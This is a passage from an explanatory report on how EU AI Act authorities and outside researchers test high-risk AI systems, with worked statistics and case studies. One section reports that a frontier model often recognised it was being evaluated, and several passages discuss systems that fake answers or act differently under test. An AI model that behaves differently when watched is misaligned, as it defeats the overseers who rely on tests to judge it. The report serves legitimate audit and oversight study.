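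IHREC wanted the body involved at every stage, with deadlines and a fast track for urgent risks. It also argued that documentation should count as insufficient if it lacks facts such as error rates for protected groups, or if the body's legal experts cannot understand it. This would help equality bodies that have no engineers, because a provider could not block a test by sending thousands of pages that are technically complete but unreadable.

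### Why requests now go through the authority

Lawmakers wanted to clarify and strengthen cooperation between the two kinds of authority, according to recital 36 of *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. A single point of contact also reduces work for companies, because without one an equality body, a data protection authority and a consumer body might each ask the same firm for the same documentation.

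The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported this aim in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), but warned that having to send requests through an intermediary might make the process less efficient. They wanted the market surveillance authority to pass requests on without judging whether they were necessary or proportionate.

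Equality and human rights bodies objected more strongly. IHREC feared that the authority would become a gatekeeper that could delay requests or filter information. College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a submission to the Dutch Senate from the country's human rights institute, includes a joint statement by Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions. The networks argued that the change would make their members depend on the authority's capacity and willingness to act. The change might also conflict with a 2024 EU directive that requires equality bodies to have effective rights to the information they need to establish discrimination.

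Civil society groups raised similar concerns in April 2026 in EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act*, also published as Amnesty International's *Open Letter*. They pointed out that fundamental-rights bodies monitor some very sensitive systems, including those used by the police, and would find it harder to request documents directly from public institutions.

The final text meets some of these objections. Lawmakers added the requirement to act without undue delay, which the EDPB and the EDPS had asked for. They also stated that Article 77 does not affect the bodies' other powers or their independence. A data protection authority can still use data protection law to demand information directly from the supermarket chain, and an equality body keeps any direct access it has under national law. This largely answers the claim that the amendment conflicts with the 2024 directive. But losing direct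 access under the AI Act will matter more in countries where equality bodies have weak investigative powers of their own.

Lawmakers did not adopt the proposal to limit market surveillance authorities to passing on requests. A fundamental-rights body is entitled to information necessary for its mandate, but Article 77 does not specify who decides what is necessary. An authority could therefore refuse a request it considers too broad.

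The new route is most awkward when the authority itself assessed the system before release, as it does for some police biometric systems. An equality body that suspects such a system of misidentifying black people more often than white people must request the file from the authority that approved the system.

### Confidentiality and police systems

Article 78, in the text from Osborne Clarke, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities must keep the data they obtain secure and delete them once they no longer need them for the original purpose. Fundamental-rights bodies have the same confidentiality duties. An equality body may therefore know from the firm's test reports that the CV-ranking program disadvantages women, yet be unable to give those reports to a woman who is suing the chain.

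The market surveillance regulation also requires authorities to publish information relevant to protecting end users. The end users of a toy or a lift are often the people at risk, but the end user of the CV-ranking program is arguably the employer, so it is unclear whether this duty helps applicants.

Member States must have a data protection authority, or another authority that meets the same legal conditions, supervise most high-risk systems used in policing, border control, immigration and asylum. The same rule applies to high-risk systems used in justice and democratic processes, although supervision must not interfere with the courts' judicial work. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security.

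If a police force or an immigration or asylum authority is the provider of the system, the technical documentation must stay on its premises. The market surveillance authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the appropriate security clearance may read it. A market surveillance authority with only one cleared inspector could lose access in practice when that person leaves.

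An authority may receive confidential information about high-risk AI that police, border, immigration or asylum agencies use for biometrics, policing or migration. If disclosing this information would endanger public and national security interests, the authority must first consult the authority that supplied it and the agency that uses the system. Authorities may not exchange sensitive operational data about these agencies' work. An inspector can therefore learn how a face-recognition program was built and tested, but may not be able to share details of the investigations in which officers used it.

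Many of these systems are registered in the non-public section of the EU database. IHREC notes that fundamental-rights bodies cannot search this section directly, and it recommended that market surveillance authorities give those bodies summaries or redacted entries. Without these, an equality body may not know that there is a system to ask about.

### Experts and laboratories

If a national authority lacks the skills to examine a system, its Member State can call on the scientific panel under Article 69. The panel is a group of independent experts that supports enforcement of the Act. The Member State may have to pay fees, which since the Omnibus must match the rate the Commission pays. According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Framework Takes Shape*, the Commission had appointed the panel by 1 June 2026. Much of the panel's work concerns the risks of general-purpose models, so it may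 have fewer specialists in areas such as credit scoring.

The European Commission's *Article 84* also requires the Commission to designate at least one *Union AI testing support structure* to test systems when authorities ask, develop new testing methods and give independent technical advice. This is intended to strengthen the Member States' own capacities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 152*. A small country could then have a credit-scoring program tested without building its own laboratory.

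For ordinary products, the market surveillance regulation requires such laboratories to be accredited public facilities that work only for public authorities. Article 84 refers to that regulation's list of tasks but does not repeat these conditions, so it is unclear whether the Commission could choose a private laboratory that also works for AI companies. The article also sets no deadline for designating a structure, and it is unclear whether the Commission has designated one yet.

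## Testing a deployed system: methods, access and the case for and against

An inspector investigating a complaint about the CV-ranking program has a customer account and the technical documentation. She still has to decide what to send to the program and what to compare the results with, and those decisions determine which faults she can find.

### Ways to test a system in use

The simplest method uses *matched test inputs*, such as two CVs that are identical except that one has a typically male first name and the other a typically female one. If the two CVs get different scores, the name caused the difference, unless the program's scores vary at random. The inspector can check for random variation by submitting the same CV twice. But matched inputs reveal little about disadvantages that come from the rest of a CV. Suppose the program marks applicants down for career breaks, which more women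 than men take to raise children. Both CVs would contain the same break and lose the same points, so the test would find no difference.

With a *covert account*, the inspector poses as an ordinary customer. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* calls this a sock puppet audit, in which an auditor sets up fake accounts or generates artificial traffic. She sees the version sold to real customers, but not the supermarket chain's own settings. Her invented retailer also has no hiring history, which matters if the program adapts to each customer's past choices.

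Queries through an API are faster. The inspector can send thousands of CVs in an hour and may get exact scores as well as shortlists. However, the firm knows who is asking and can limit the number of queries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that such limits may prevent statistically significant results. It also notes that filters in a finished product can hide what the underlying model can do. An inspector looking for discrimination should still leave the filters on, because applicants encounter the whole product.

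She can also *replay logged cases* by running real applications from the chain's logs through the program again. If the program always gives the same CV the same score, a mismatch means that someone has changed the program or its settings, or that the log is wrong. The inspector can then change one detail in each application and see how the score changes. This method tests the program on the chain's real applicants, but it works only if the log contains the full inputs and the chain has kept it. It also can't show whether the program was right to reject someone, since nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

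For a test on a copy, the provider installs the program on a separate server. The inspector can send it as many CVs as she likes without disturbing anyone, and can remove an input, such as the postcode, to measure its effect. But the copy may differ from the live system. To check, she can send the same 300 CVs to the copy and, through a covert account with the same settings, to the live system. If all 300 pairs of scores match, she can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of similar CVs would get a different score. A test on a copy also leaves out the recruiter, who may override the ranking or never look past the top ten.

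Some methods collect information from the people affected. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes six ways for regulators to inspect social media platforms, including user surveys and crowd-sourced audits. An authority could similarly ask a few thousand job applicants for their CVs and the outcomes of their applications. This would cover the whole hiring process, including the recruiter's decisions, but people who suspect unfair treatment are probably more likely to volunteer.

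### How many applications a test needs

Suppose the program selects 50% of men and 45% of equally qualified women. The inspector samples *n* men and *n* women and compares their selection rates. Even if her samples are random, the measured gap will differ somewhat from the true 5 percentage points.

A yes-or-no decision with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). For independent samples, the variance of the measured gap is therefore:

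(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / *n* = 0.4975 / *n*

The square root of this number is the *standard error*, which measures how much the measured gap typically varies from one sample to the next.

At the 5% significance level, the inspector reports a difference only if the measured gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the program treated both groups equally, chance would produce a gap that large in only one test in twenty. She also wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For this, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, so it must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

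0.05 = 2.80 × √(0.4975 / *n*)

*n* = 2.80² × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The inspector needs about 1,560 applications from each group, or 3,120 in total. The standard error is then 1.8 percentage points, and she reports any gap above 3.5 points. With only 500 from each group, she would miss the real gap nearly two times in three. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many applications, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

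The calculation covers one comparison. If the inspector also compares age groups, nationalities and other characteristics, making 20 independent comparisons in all, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the program treats everyone equally. She can set a stricter threshold for each comparison, or treat the first result as a lead and repeat the test with new CVs.

### What matched pairs change

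With matched pairs, the inspector no longer has to worry that the men in her sample happened to have better CVs. The sample size then depends mainly on how often the two versions of a CV get different decisions. Let *b* be the share of pairs in which the program selects only the man's version, and *c* the share in which it selects only the woman's. The gap is *b* − *c*, and the number of pairs she needs is:

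*n* = 2.80² × (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / (*b* − *c*)²

The table applies this formula to the same gap of 5 percentage points.

| Pairs with different decisions | Only the man's version selected | Only the woman's version selected | Pairs needed | CVs to submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 1,560 | 3,120 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 620 | 1,240 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 310 | 620 |

In the first row, the decisions on the two versions are as unrelated as decisions on two strangers, so matching doesn't reduce the number of CVs the inspector needs. In the last row, the program treats 90% of pairs alike, and she needs only a fifth as many CVs. She won't know these shares in advance, but she could estimate them roughly from a trial with 100 pairs.

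This could make the earlier test with the small retailer's subscription practical. With independent samples, detecting a gap between 20% and 18% required about 12,000 CVs, or two years at 500 a month. If only 4% of matched pairs get different decisions, about 780 pairs are enough, which she can submit in just over three months.

The smaller sample of matched pairs measures only the effect of the name. To find out whether the program disadvantages women through career breaks, the inspector can compare real applicants, allowing for differences in their qualifications. Or she can create another set of pairs in which only the career break differs, and then check how many more women than men have one.

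If the inspector submits both versions for the same vacancy, they compete with each other, and the program may reject one as a duplicate. She can avoid this by submitting them for two test vacancies with otherwise identical applicants. A name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, so she needs many names, as well as many original CVs.

### Access to outputs, internals and documents

The methods so far rely mainly on the program's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, which the table applies to the CV-ranking program.

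| Access | What the tester gets | What an inspector could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of her choice | Measure the gap between men and women |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | See how close a rejected CV came to selection |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations, and the ability to retrain it | Check whether the model infers an applicant's sex from other details |
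| Outside-the-box | Documentation, source code, training data and internal test results | Find groups that the firm never tested |

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a system's outputs. Auditors cannot try every input, so they can easily miss rare failures. A system may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. And a developer who knows the test cases can change how the system responds to them without fixing the underlying problem.

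Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of internal access with a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal calculations show whether the user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot will not adapt its answers to the user's politics. An inspector could check in the same way whether the CV-ranking program represents an applicant's sex, although Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

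*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

The access an auditor needs seems to depend on what the auditor is looking for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates audits, varying the number of queries, the depth of access and the size of the auditor's own analysis program. The first audit estimated how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups. With a sufficiently large analysis program, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, whereas access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This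 makes sense, since a gap between two groups is a property of the outputs.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Detection improved when the auditor could see the raw scores and the internal calculations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that faking many layers of calculations convincingly is harder than swapping one answer.

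These were small classifiers with five input features and artificial data, so the exact figures are weak evidence about commercial software. The comparison is still useful to the inspector. If she wants to measure the gap in shortlisting rates, she should first ask for a higher query limit. If she suspects the firm is faking its answers, internal access becomes more important. Unlike the simulated auditor, she can also send the same CVs through a covert account and compare the results.

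Deeper access does not solve every problem. In a third audit, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. With full access and as much data as possible, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on new kinds, where guessing would score 0.5.

Outside testers of the most advanced models often get only black-box access, and only at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator who needs the developer's cooperation to see more. By contrast, authorities checking high-risk systems under the AI Act have a clearer right to see documents than to query the live program.

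### The cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. Before carmakers could sell a new model, it had to pass a laboratory emissions test on rollers. The test followed a fixed schedule of speeds, which manufacturers knew in advance.

Volkswagen programmed its engines to recognise this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software did this using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The exhaust controls worked fully during a test, but the software made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs.

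The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation, discovered this while seeking measurements to show that diesel cars were cleaner in the United States than in Europe, as it expected. In 2013, its contractors at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle and back. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of NOx, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, had mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests on rollers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air quality regulator.

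The road measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. The California regulator tested updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company gave an adequate explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a *defeat device*, in this case software that weakened emission controls outside the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe.

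After measurements from outside had exposed the problem, computer scientists in Bochum and San Diego examined the engine software and found the mechanism behind it, code that compared the car's journey with the profile of the official test.

European authorities had a warning well before 2015. In 2011, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, published road measurements showing that diesel cars emitted far more NOx than the limits allowed. EU law had banned defeat devices since 2007, but national authorities had no duty to test cars on the road and largely relied on the laboratory results. In 2017, a European Parliament committee of inquiry criticised the Commission and the Member States for failing to investigate.

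### Checks on cars already in use

The European Commission proposed new vehicle approval rules in January 2016. Lawmakers adopted them as *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), and they have applied since 1 September 2020. Each Member State must carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country with 2.8 million registrations must run at least 70 tests, and a country with 100,000 must run at least five.

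Authorities must check documents and, where appropriate, run laboratory or road tests. They can also demand access to software and algorithms if they consider it necessary, without first exhausting other methods. Under the AI Act, an inspector must exhaust other methods before she can see source code. The regulation also bans designs that make a car perform differently during a test and break the rules in normal use.

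The Commission must also test vehicles. European Energy Innovation's *New rules on cleaner and safer cars now apply across Europe* describes this as part of the response to the Volkswagen scandal. The Commission may hire a testing service, but not the one that tested the model for its original approval. Manufacturers must provide the settings needed to repeat the approval test, and the Commission must publish its findings.

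Manufacturers must also give test data to *recognised third parties*. To qualify, an organisation must show a legitimate interest in public safety or environmental protection and have access to adequate testing facilities. Authorities must consider the results these organisations publish when they carry out their checks, but only tests by or for a public authority count when deciding whether a car complies.

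Road testing appears to have helped reduce NOx emissions from vehicles. JRC's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), based on measurements since 2016, calls it a "game-changer" for NOx. Road tests had by then also become part of the approval procedure for new models, so the improvement does not come from post-approval checks alone.

Separate emissions rules require the authority that approved a car to test vehicles in service. Sweden's Transport Agency tested 79 cars in 2025, and 77 passed, according to Lindell's *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* (2026). One of the two failures was an extreme outlier that the agency was still investigating. In Britain, which has kept similar rules, every group of cars in the official programme passed, according to VCA's *ISC annual report 2025*.

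High pass rates could mean that regular testing deters cheating or that manufacturers can predict the tests, and these reports do not show which. Accredited laboratories are allowed to carry out the same tests, but permission achieves little if they lack the money or a reason to test, and Lindell's summary table shows no laboratory tests for 2025.

The AI Act sets no minimum number of tests, so a national authority could go a whole year without testing any AI system and without missing any target in the Act. The Act also does not expressly ban systems that behave differently during testing, but a provider that built one would probably still break the law, because high-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifetime.

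The regulation for cars also requires the authorities that approve vehicles to be strictly separate from those that check them later, whereas the AI Act gives both roles to the same authority for some police biometric systems.

### AI models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise the emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, and recent models often do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026 to see whether it would behave as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases.

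A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% figure does not measure how often it changed its behaviour. But a good result is weaker evidence when the model may have recognised the test. The figure also comes from one of the most capable general-purpose models. A simple scoring formula cannot recognise a test on its own, although its provider could add code that detects an inspector's account, as Volkswagen's software detected the test rollers.

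A hiring program built on a large language model could be affected in either way. Hundreds of CVs with the same layout, invented employers and evenly spaced submission times would be easy to recognise. The inspector can make her test harder to detect by using realistic CVs with the usual typing errors, submitting them over several weeks and never reusing a set.

She can also compare her results with what happened to real applicants, which is the closest equivalent to measuring a car on the road. If the program treats men and women equally in her test but the chain's logs show a large gap between similarly qualified applicants, the likely explanations are that the matched pairs missed an indirect disadvantage, such as a penalty for career breaks, or that the program treats test applications differently from real ones. Replaying the logged applications on a copy of the program would help her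 find out which.

### Should authorities run their own tests?

Supporters argue that someone other than the provider should choose the test cases, because even an honest firm tends to test for the problems its developers thought of. An authority can look for other problems and test the program with the chain's own settings. The sepsis program, for example, scored worse at the University of Michigan than in its developer's tests.

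Critics can reply that officials will understand the program less well than its developers do, and that the firm will advertise a clean result as government approval. There are also few agreed methods. DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, from a forum of British regulators, warns that an audit without agreed standards can provide only advice, not assurance.

An authority can reduce these problems by publishing the version it tested, the settings, the kind of access it had, the number of inputs and the smallest gap it could reliably detect. If it finds no difference across 310 matched pairs, it can say that names probably do not cause a gap of 5 percentage points, but not that the program is fair. The authority should also let the provider repeat the test and dispute the result, but only after it has secured the evidence.

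### Trade secrets and security

Providers object that testers could leak a model that cost millions to develop. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues support Google's claim for measuring gaps between groups, but not for detecting faked answers.

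Letting authorities see only a system's outputs would not remove the risk of a leak either. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use an ordinary API to extract training data or build a cheaper imitation of a model. A rule that banned all testing with any risk of a leak would therefore ban the provider's own customers too.

Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards:

- The provider keeps the model on its own servers and runs the tester's analyses there, so the tester can study the internals without being able to copy them.
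- The tester develops the analysis on a mock version of the model and data, and the provider then runs it on the real ones.
- The tester works in a secure room on the provider's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.
- Confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules apply to testers, as they do to financial auditors.

They add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. However, the first three safeguards let the provider see how the authority tests, or at least when. A dishonest provider could then prepare a better-behaved version of the system for the tests. Authorities therefore still need covert tests to check the results they get on the provider's servers.

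A test can also reveal how to defeat a system. If an inspector finds that a certain kind of make-up fools a border gate's face recognition, publishing the details would help people cross under a false identity. The authority can tell the provider first, then publish that the system failed but withhold the method until the provider has fixed the problem.

### Privacy, live services and cost

Replaying real job applications means processing the personal data of people who never agreed to take part in a test. An inspector may also need to know their ethnicity or health to check whether the program disadvantages them. Supporters of such tests reply that the program has already processed these applications, and that applicants can't easily discover discrimination themselves.

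The inspector can avoid most of the intrusion by starting with fictitious CVs and using real ones only if she suspects an indirect disadvantage. She can then rerun the real CVs on the chain's own computers, remove names and addresses once she no longer needs them, and take away only the totals. Even totals can identify people in small groups. If only one applicant to a shop uses a wheelchair, the selection rate for wheelchair users shows whether that person was selected.

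Covert tests can harm people outside the investigation. In the earlier example, each supermarket chain received 600 applications a year. A test with 620 fictitious CVs would more than double that number, waste the recruiters' time and possibly push real applicants off the shortlist. If the program learns from the recruiters' choices, the fictitious CVs could also distort its later decisions. Testing a copy of the program with the chain's settings avoids these problems, so the inspector should limit live tests to the few dozen CVs she needs to confirm that the copy behaves like the original.

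For some systems, even a small live test would be irresponsible. If the authority tested the fire brigade's program with false emergency calls, a crew might be answering one when a real fire breaks out. The authority can instead run recorded calls through a separate copy of the program to see how it ranks them, and observe the dispatchers during real shifts to see how they use the ranking.

The last objection is cost. Sending 620 CVs to a program is cheap, but the authority also has to pay people who can design the test, interpret the results and defend them in court. Testing every system this way would be wasteful. An authority can choose which systems to test based on complaints, gaps in the technical documentation and the number of people affected. It can then start with a trial of 100 pairs before paying for a full study.

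National authorities can also share the work, since the same program may be on sale in a dozen countries. The car regulation allows one Member State's authority to run required tests for another. Sharing works best for faults in the program itself, while a fault that comes from one chain's settings or applicants still needs a local test.

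## Testing by researchers, journalists and private auditors

People outside the companies and the authorities measured the emissions of Volkswagen's diesels on the road and checked the sepsis program on new patients. Outsiders have no duty to test anything and cannot order a correction. But they can choose a system no authority has looked at, test for faults its developer never considered, and publish what they find.

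Some of the most detailed outside tests of AI in Europe concern software that selects welfare recipients for fraud checks. Such systems will probably count as high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to decide on benefits. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries to find out how these systems work.

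### Rotterdam: the whole model

Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model turned 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance, into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 a year. Some had to show their bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others.

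Lighthouse Reports needed nearly two years to obtain the material. The city released the source code first and the trained model later. For privacy reasons, it refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the file with the charts turned out to contain the data, without names or postcodes.

The journalists could now run a matched-input test on everyone in the training data. To measure the effect of sex, they made two copies of the data, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman. They scored both copies and counted how many people in each scored above the threshold for the riskiest 10%. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to exceed it. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch to exceed it. When the journalists changed several characteristics at once, a migrant mother was more than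 five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

The journalists also compared the real groups and found that parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times their share of the data. When they changed everyone's record to show one child and left everything else the same, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

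The training data also included too few young people, with only 52 under 27 when a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than anything else, and young people scored highest.

The journalists did not know which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could not tell whether the groups with higher scores committed more fraud. The data were also unusual because about half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients the city had picked at random.

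Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had given similar results. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had already stopped using the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors criticised it. The investigation came too late to protect anyone from the model, but it showed the public how the model had worked.

### Sweden: results without the model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a model to choose which parents to investigate when they claimed an allowance for staying at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked the agency about its models for three years. It withheld almost everything, saying that fraudsters could use the information. As an experiment, the journalists requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it declared those confidential too.

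The journalists got their data from ISF, the agency's official supervisor. ISF had concluded in 2018 that the model did not ensure equal treatment, but the agency rejected that conclusion. The data behind ISF's report covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

The journalists could run the test because the random cases showed roughly what share of all applicants were women and how often women made mistakes in their applications. From this, they estimated how many of the roughly 978,000 applicants were women who had made no mistake, and what share of those women the model had flagged. They did the same for men and other groups.

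Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to flag them. Among people who had made no mistake, it flagged women at 1.7 times the rate of men, and people with a foreign background at 2.4 times the rate of others. These ratios compare small risks, because the model flagged only about one applicant in 190. But its flags were correct 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish background.

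The agency had written its own fairness test, and the model would have passed it. The test's first step allowed a group's share of the flagged cases to differ from its share of the random sample, as long as it did not double, halve or change by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of the flagged cases could drop to just over 22%. The agency could then have investigated about 3.5 women for every man without having to examine the difference further.

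The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis, but argued that being wrongly selected for investigation is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This is hard to accept, since an investigation can delay money that a family needs. The agency also would not explain why it had a fairness test if selection did no harm.

Amnesty International (2024), which had reviewed the method, called on the agency to stop using the system immediately. On 19 June 2025, seven months after the article was published, Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry and cited the article as one of its reasons (IMY, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency replied in September that it had switched the model off about a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (IMY, *Beslut efter tillsyn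 enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

It is unclear how much the journalists contributed to this result. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* quotes a spokesperson for the agency as saying it had stopped using the model to assess whether it complied with the AI Act. But the agency had kept using the model after the supervisor made similar criticisms in 2018, and the inquiry began only after the journalists' article. Because there was no ruling, other agencies with similar models learned nothing about what the law allows.

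### What each kind of access can show

In Amsterdam, data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the journalists, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests and the city ran them and returned the totals. Amsterdam had already tried to correct its model's bias against foreign nationals. In a live pilot in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreign nationals, and women 22% more often than men. The city abandoned it that November.

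| Place | What the journalists had | What they could establish | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Code, model and training data | How much each characteristic changed a score | Whether high-scoring groups broke the rules more often |
| Sweden | Results of past investigations | Which groups the model wrongly flagged more often | What in the model caused this |
| Amsterdam | Code, and totals from tests the city ran | How the errors changed between development and live use | Whether the city's totals were correct |

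Amsterdam's arrangement protects privacy and could work for private companies too, but a dishonest company could invent the totals. Even Amsterdam, which seems to have acted in good faith, could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

All three organisations were public bodies, which have to answer freedom-of-information requests. The firm that sells the CV-ranking program doesn't have to, so a researcher can test the program only as a customer, on the firm's terms.

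### Bans, lawsuits and company rules

An inspector has a legal power to acquire the program under a cover identity, but a researcher who opens an account for an invented retailer may be breaking her contract with the firm, which can close the account before she has enough data.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) documented this problem for chatbots and image generators. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the work needed to find safety faults, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. Companies could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, and the paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator produced what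 he called plagiarism, and replacing his accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

Testers also risk being sued under American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and a tester who makes a model do something its developer forbids might be accused of this. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI responded that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

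Longpre and colleagues based their account of how this affects research largely on informal conversations with people in the field. They acknowledge that this group was not typical, because it excluded anyone the risks had deterred completely. The people they spoke to said that researchers chose safer topics, shared their most sensitive findings only with friends, or waited to see what happened to others.

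### Protection for good-faith testing

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing faults. These rules usually require researchers to report a fault privately and wait, often 90 days, before publishing it. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company would not suspend these researchers' accounts, or would at least offer an independent appeal.

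Companies already made similar promises to people who look for security holes, but most of those promises did not cover tests for bias or harmful output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This made the promise least reliable after an embarrassing discovery, when a researcher most needed its protection.

Companies could tell researchers from criminals by letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for those they approve, or by reviewing account suspensions afterwards. Companies' promises would not protect anyone from criminal charges or from legal action by a third party such as a copyright owner, so Longpre and colleagues also wanted governments to act. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that the US Congress had encouraged protection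 for security research but not yet for research on AI safety.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which connects businesses with people who look for faults in their software, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to waive some of their terms of service and to support researchers if others sue them. Adoption is voluntary, and the safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A supermarket chain that adopted it could not give anyone permission to test the software firm's CV-ranking program.

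The US Department of Justice has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research since 2022. HackerOne asked the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI, but had received no further guidance when it published its standard for AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

The EU has gone further for the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The code is voluntary, and the company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators.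 The code also covers only the underlying model, so it doesn't protect someone who tests a hiring product built on that model.

### A right to platform data, but not to high-risk AI

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to examine a high-risk system. However, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives *vetted researchers* a right to internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study *systemic risks*, such as effects on elections or fundamental rights.

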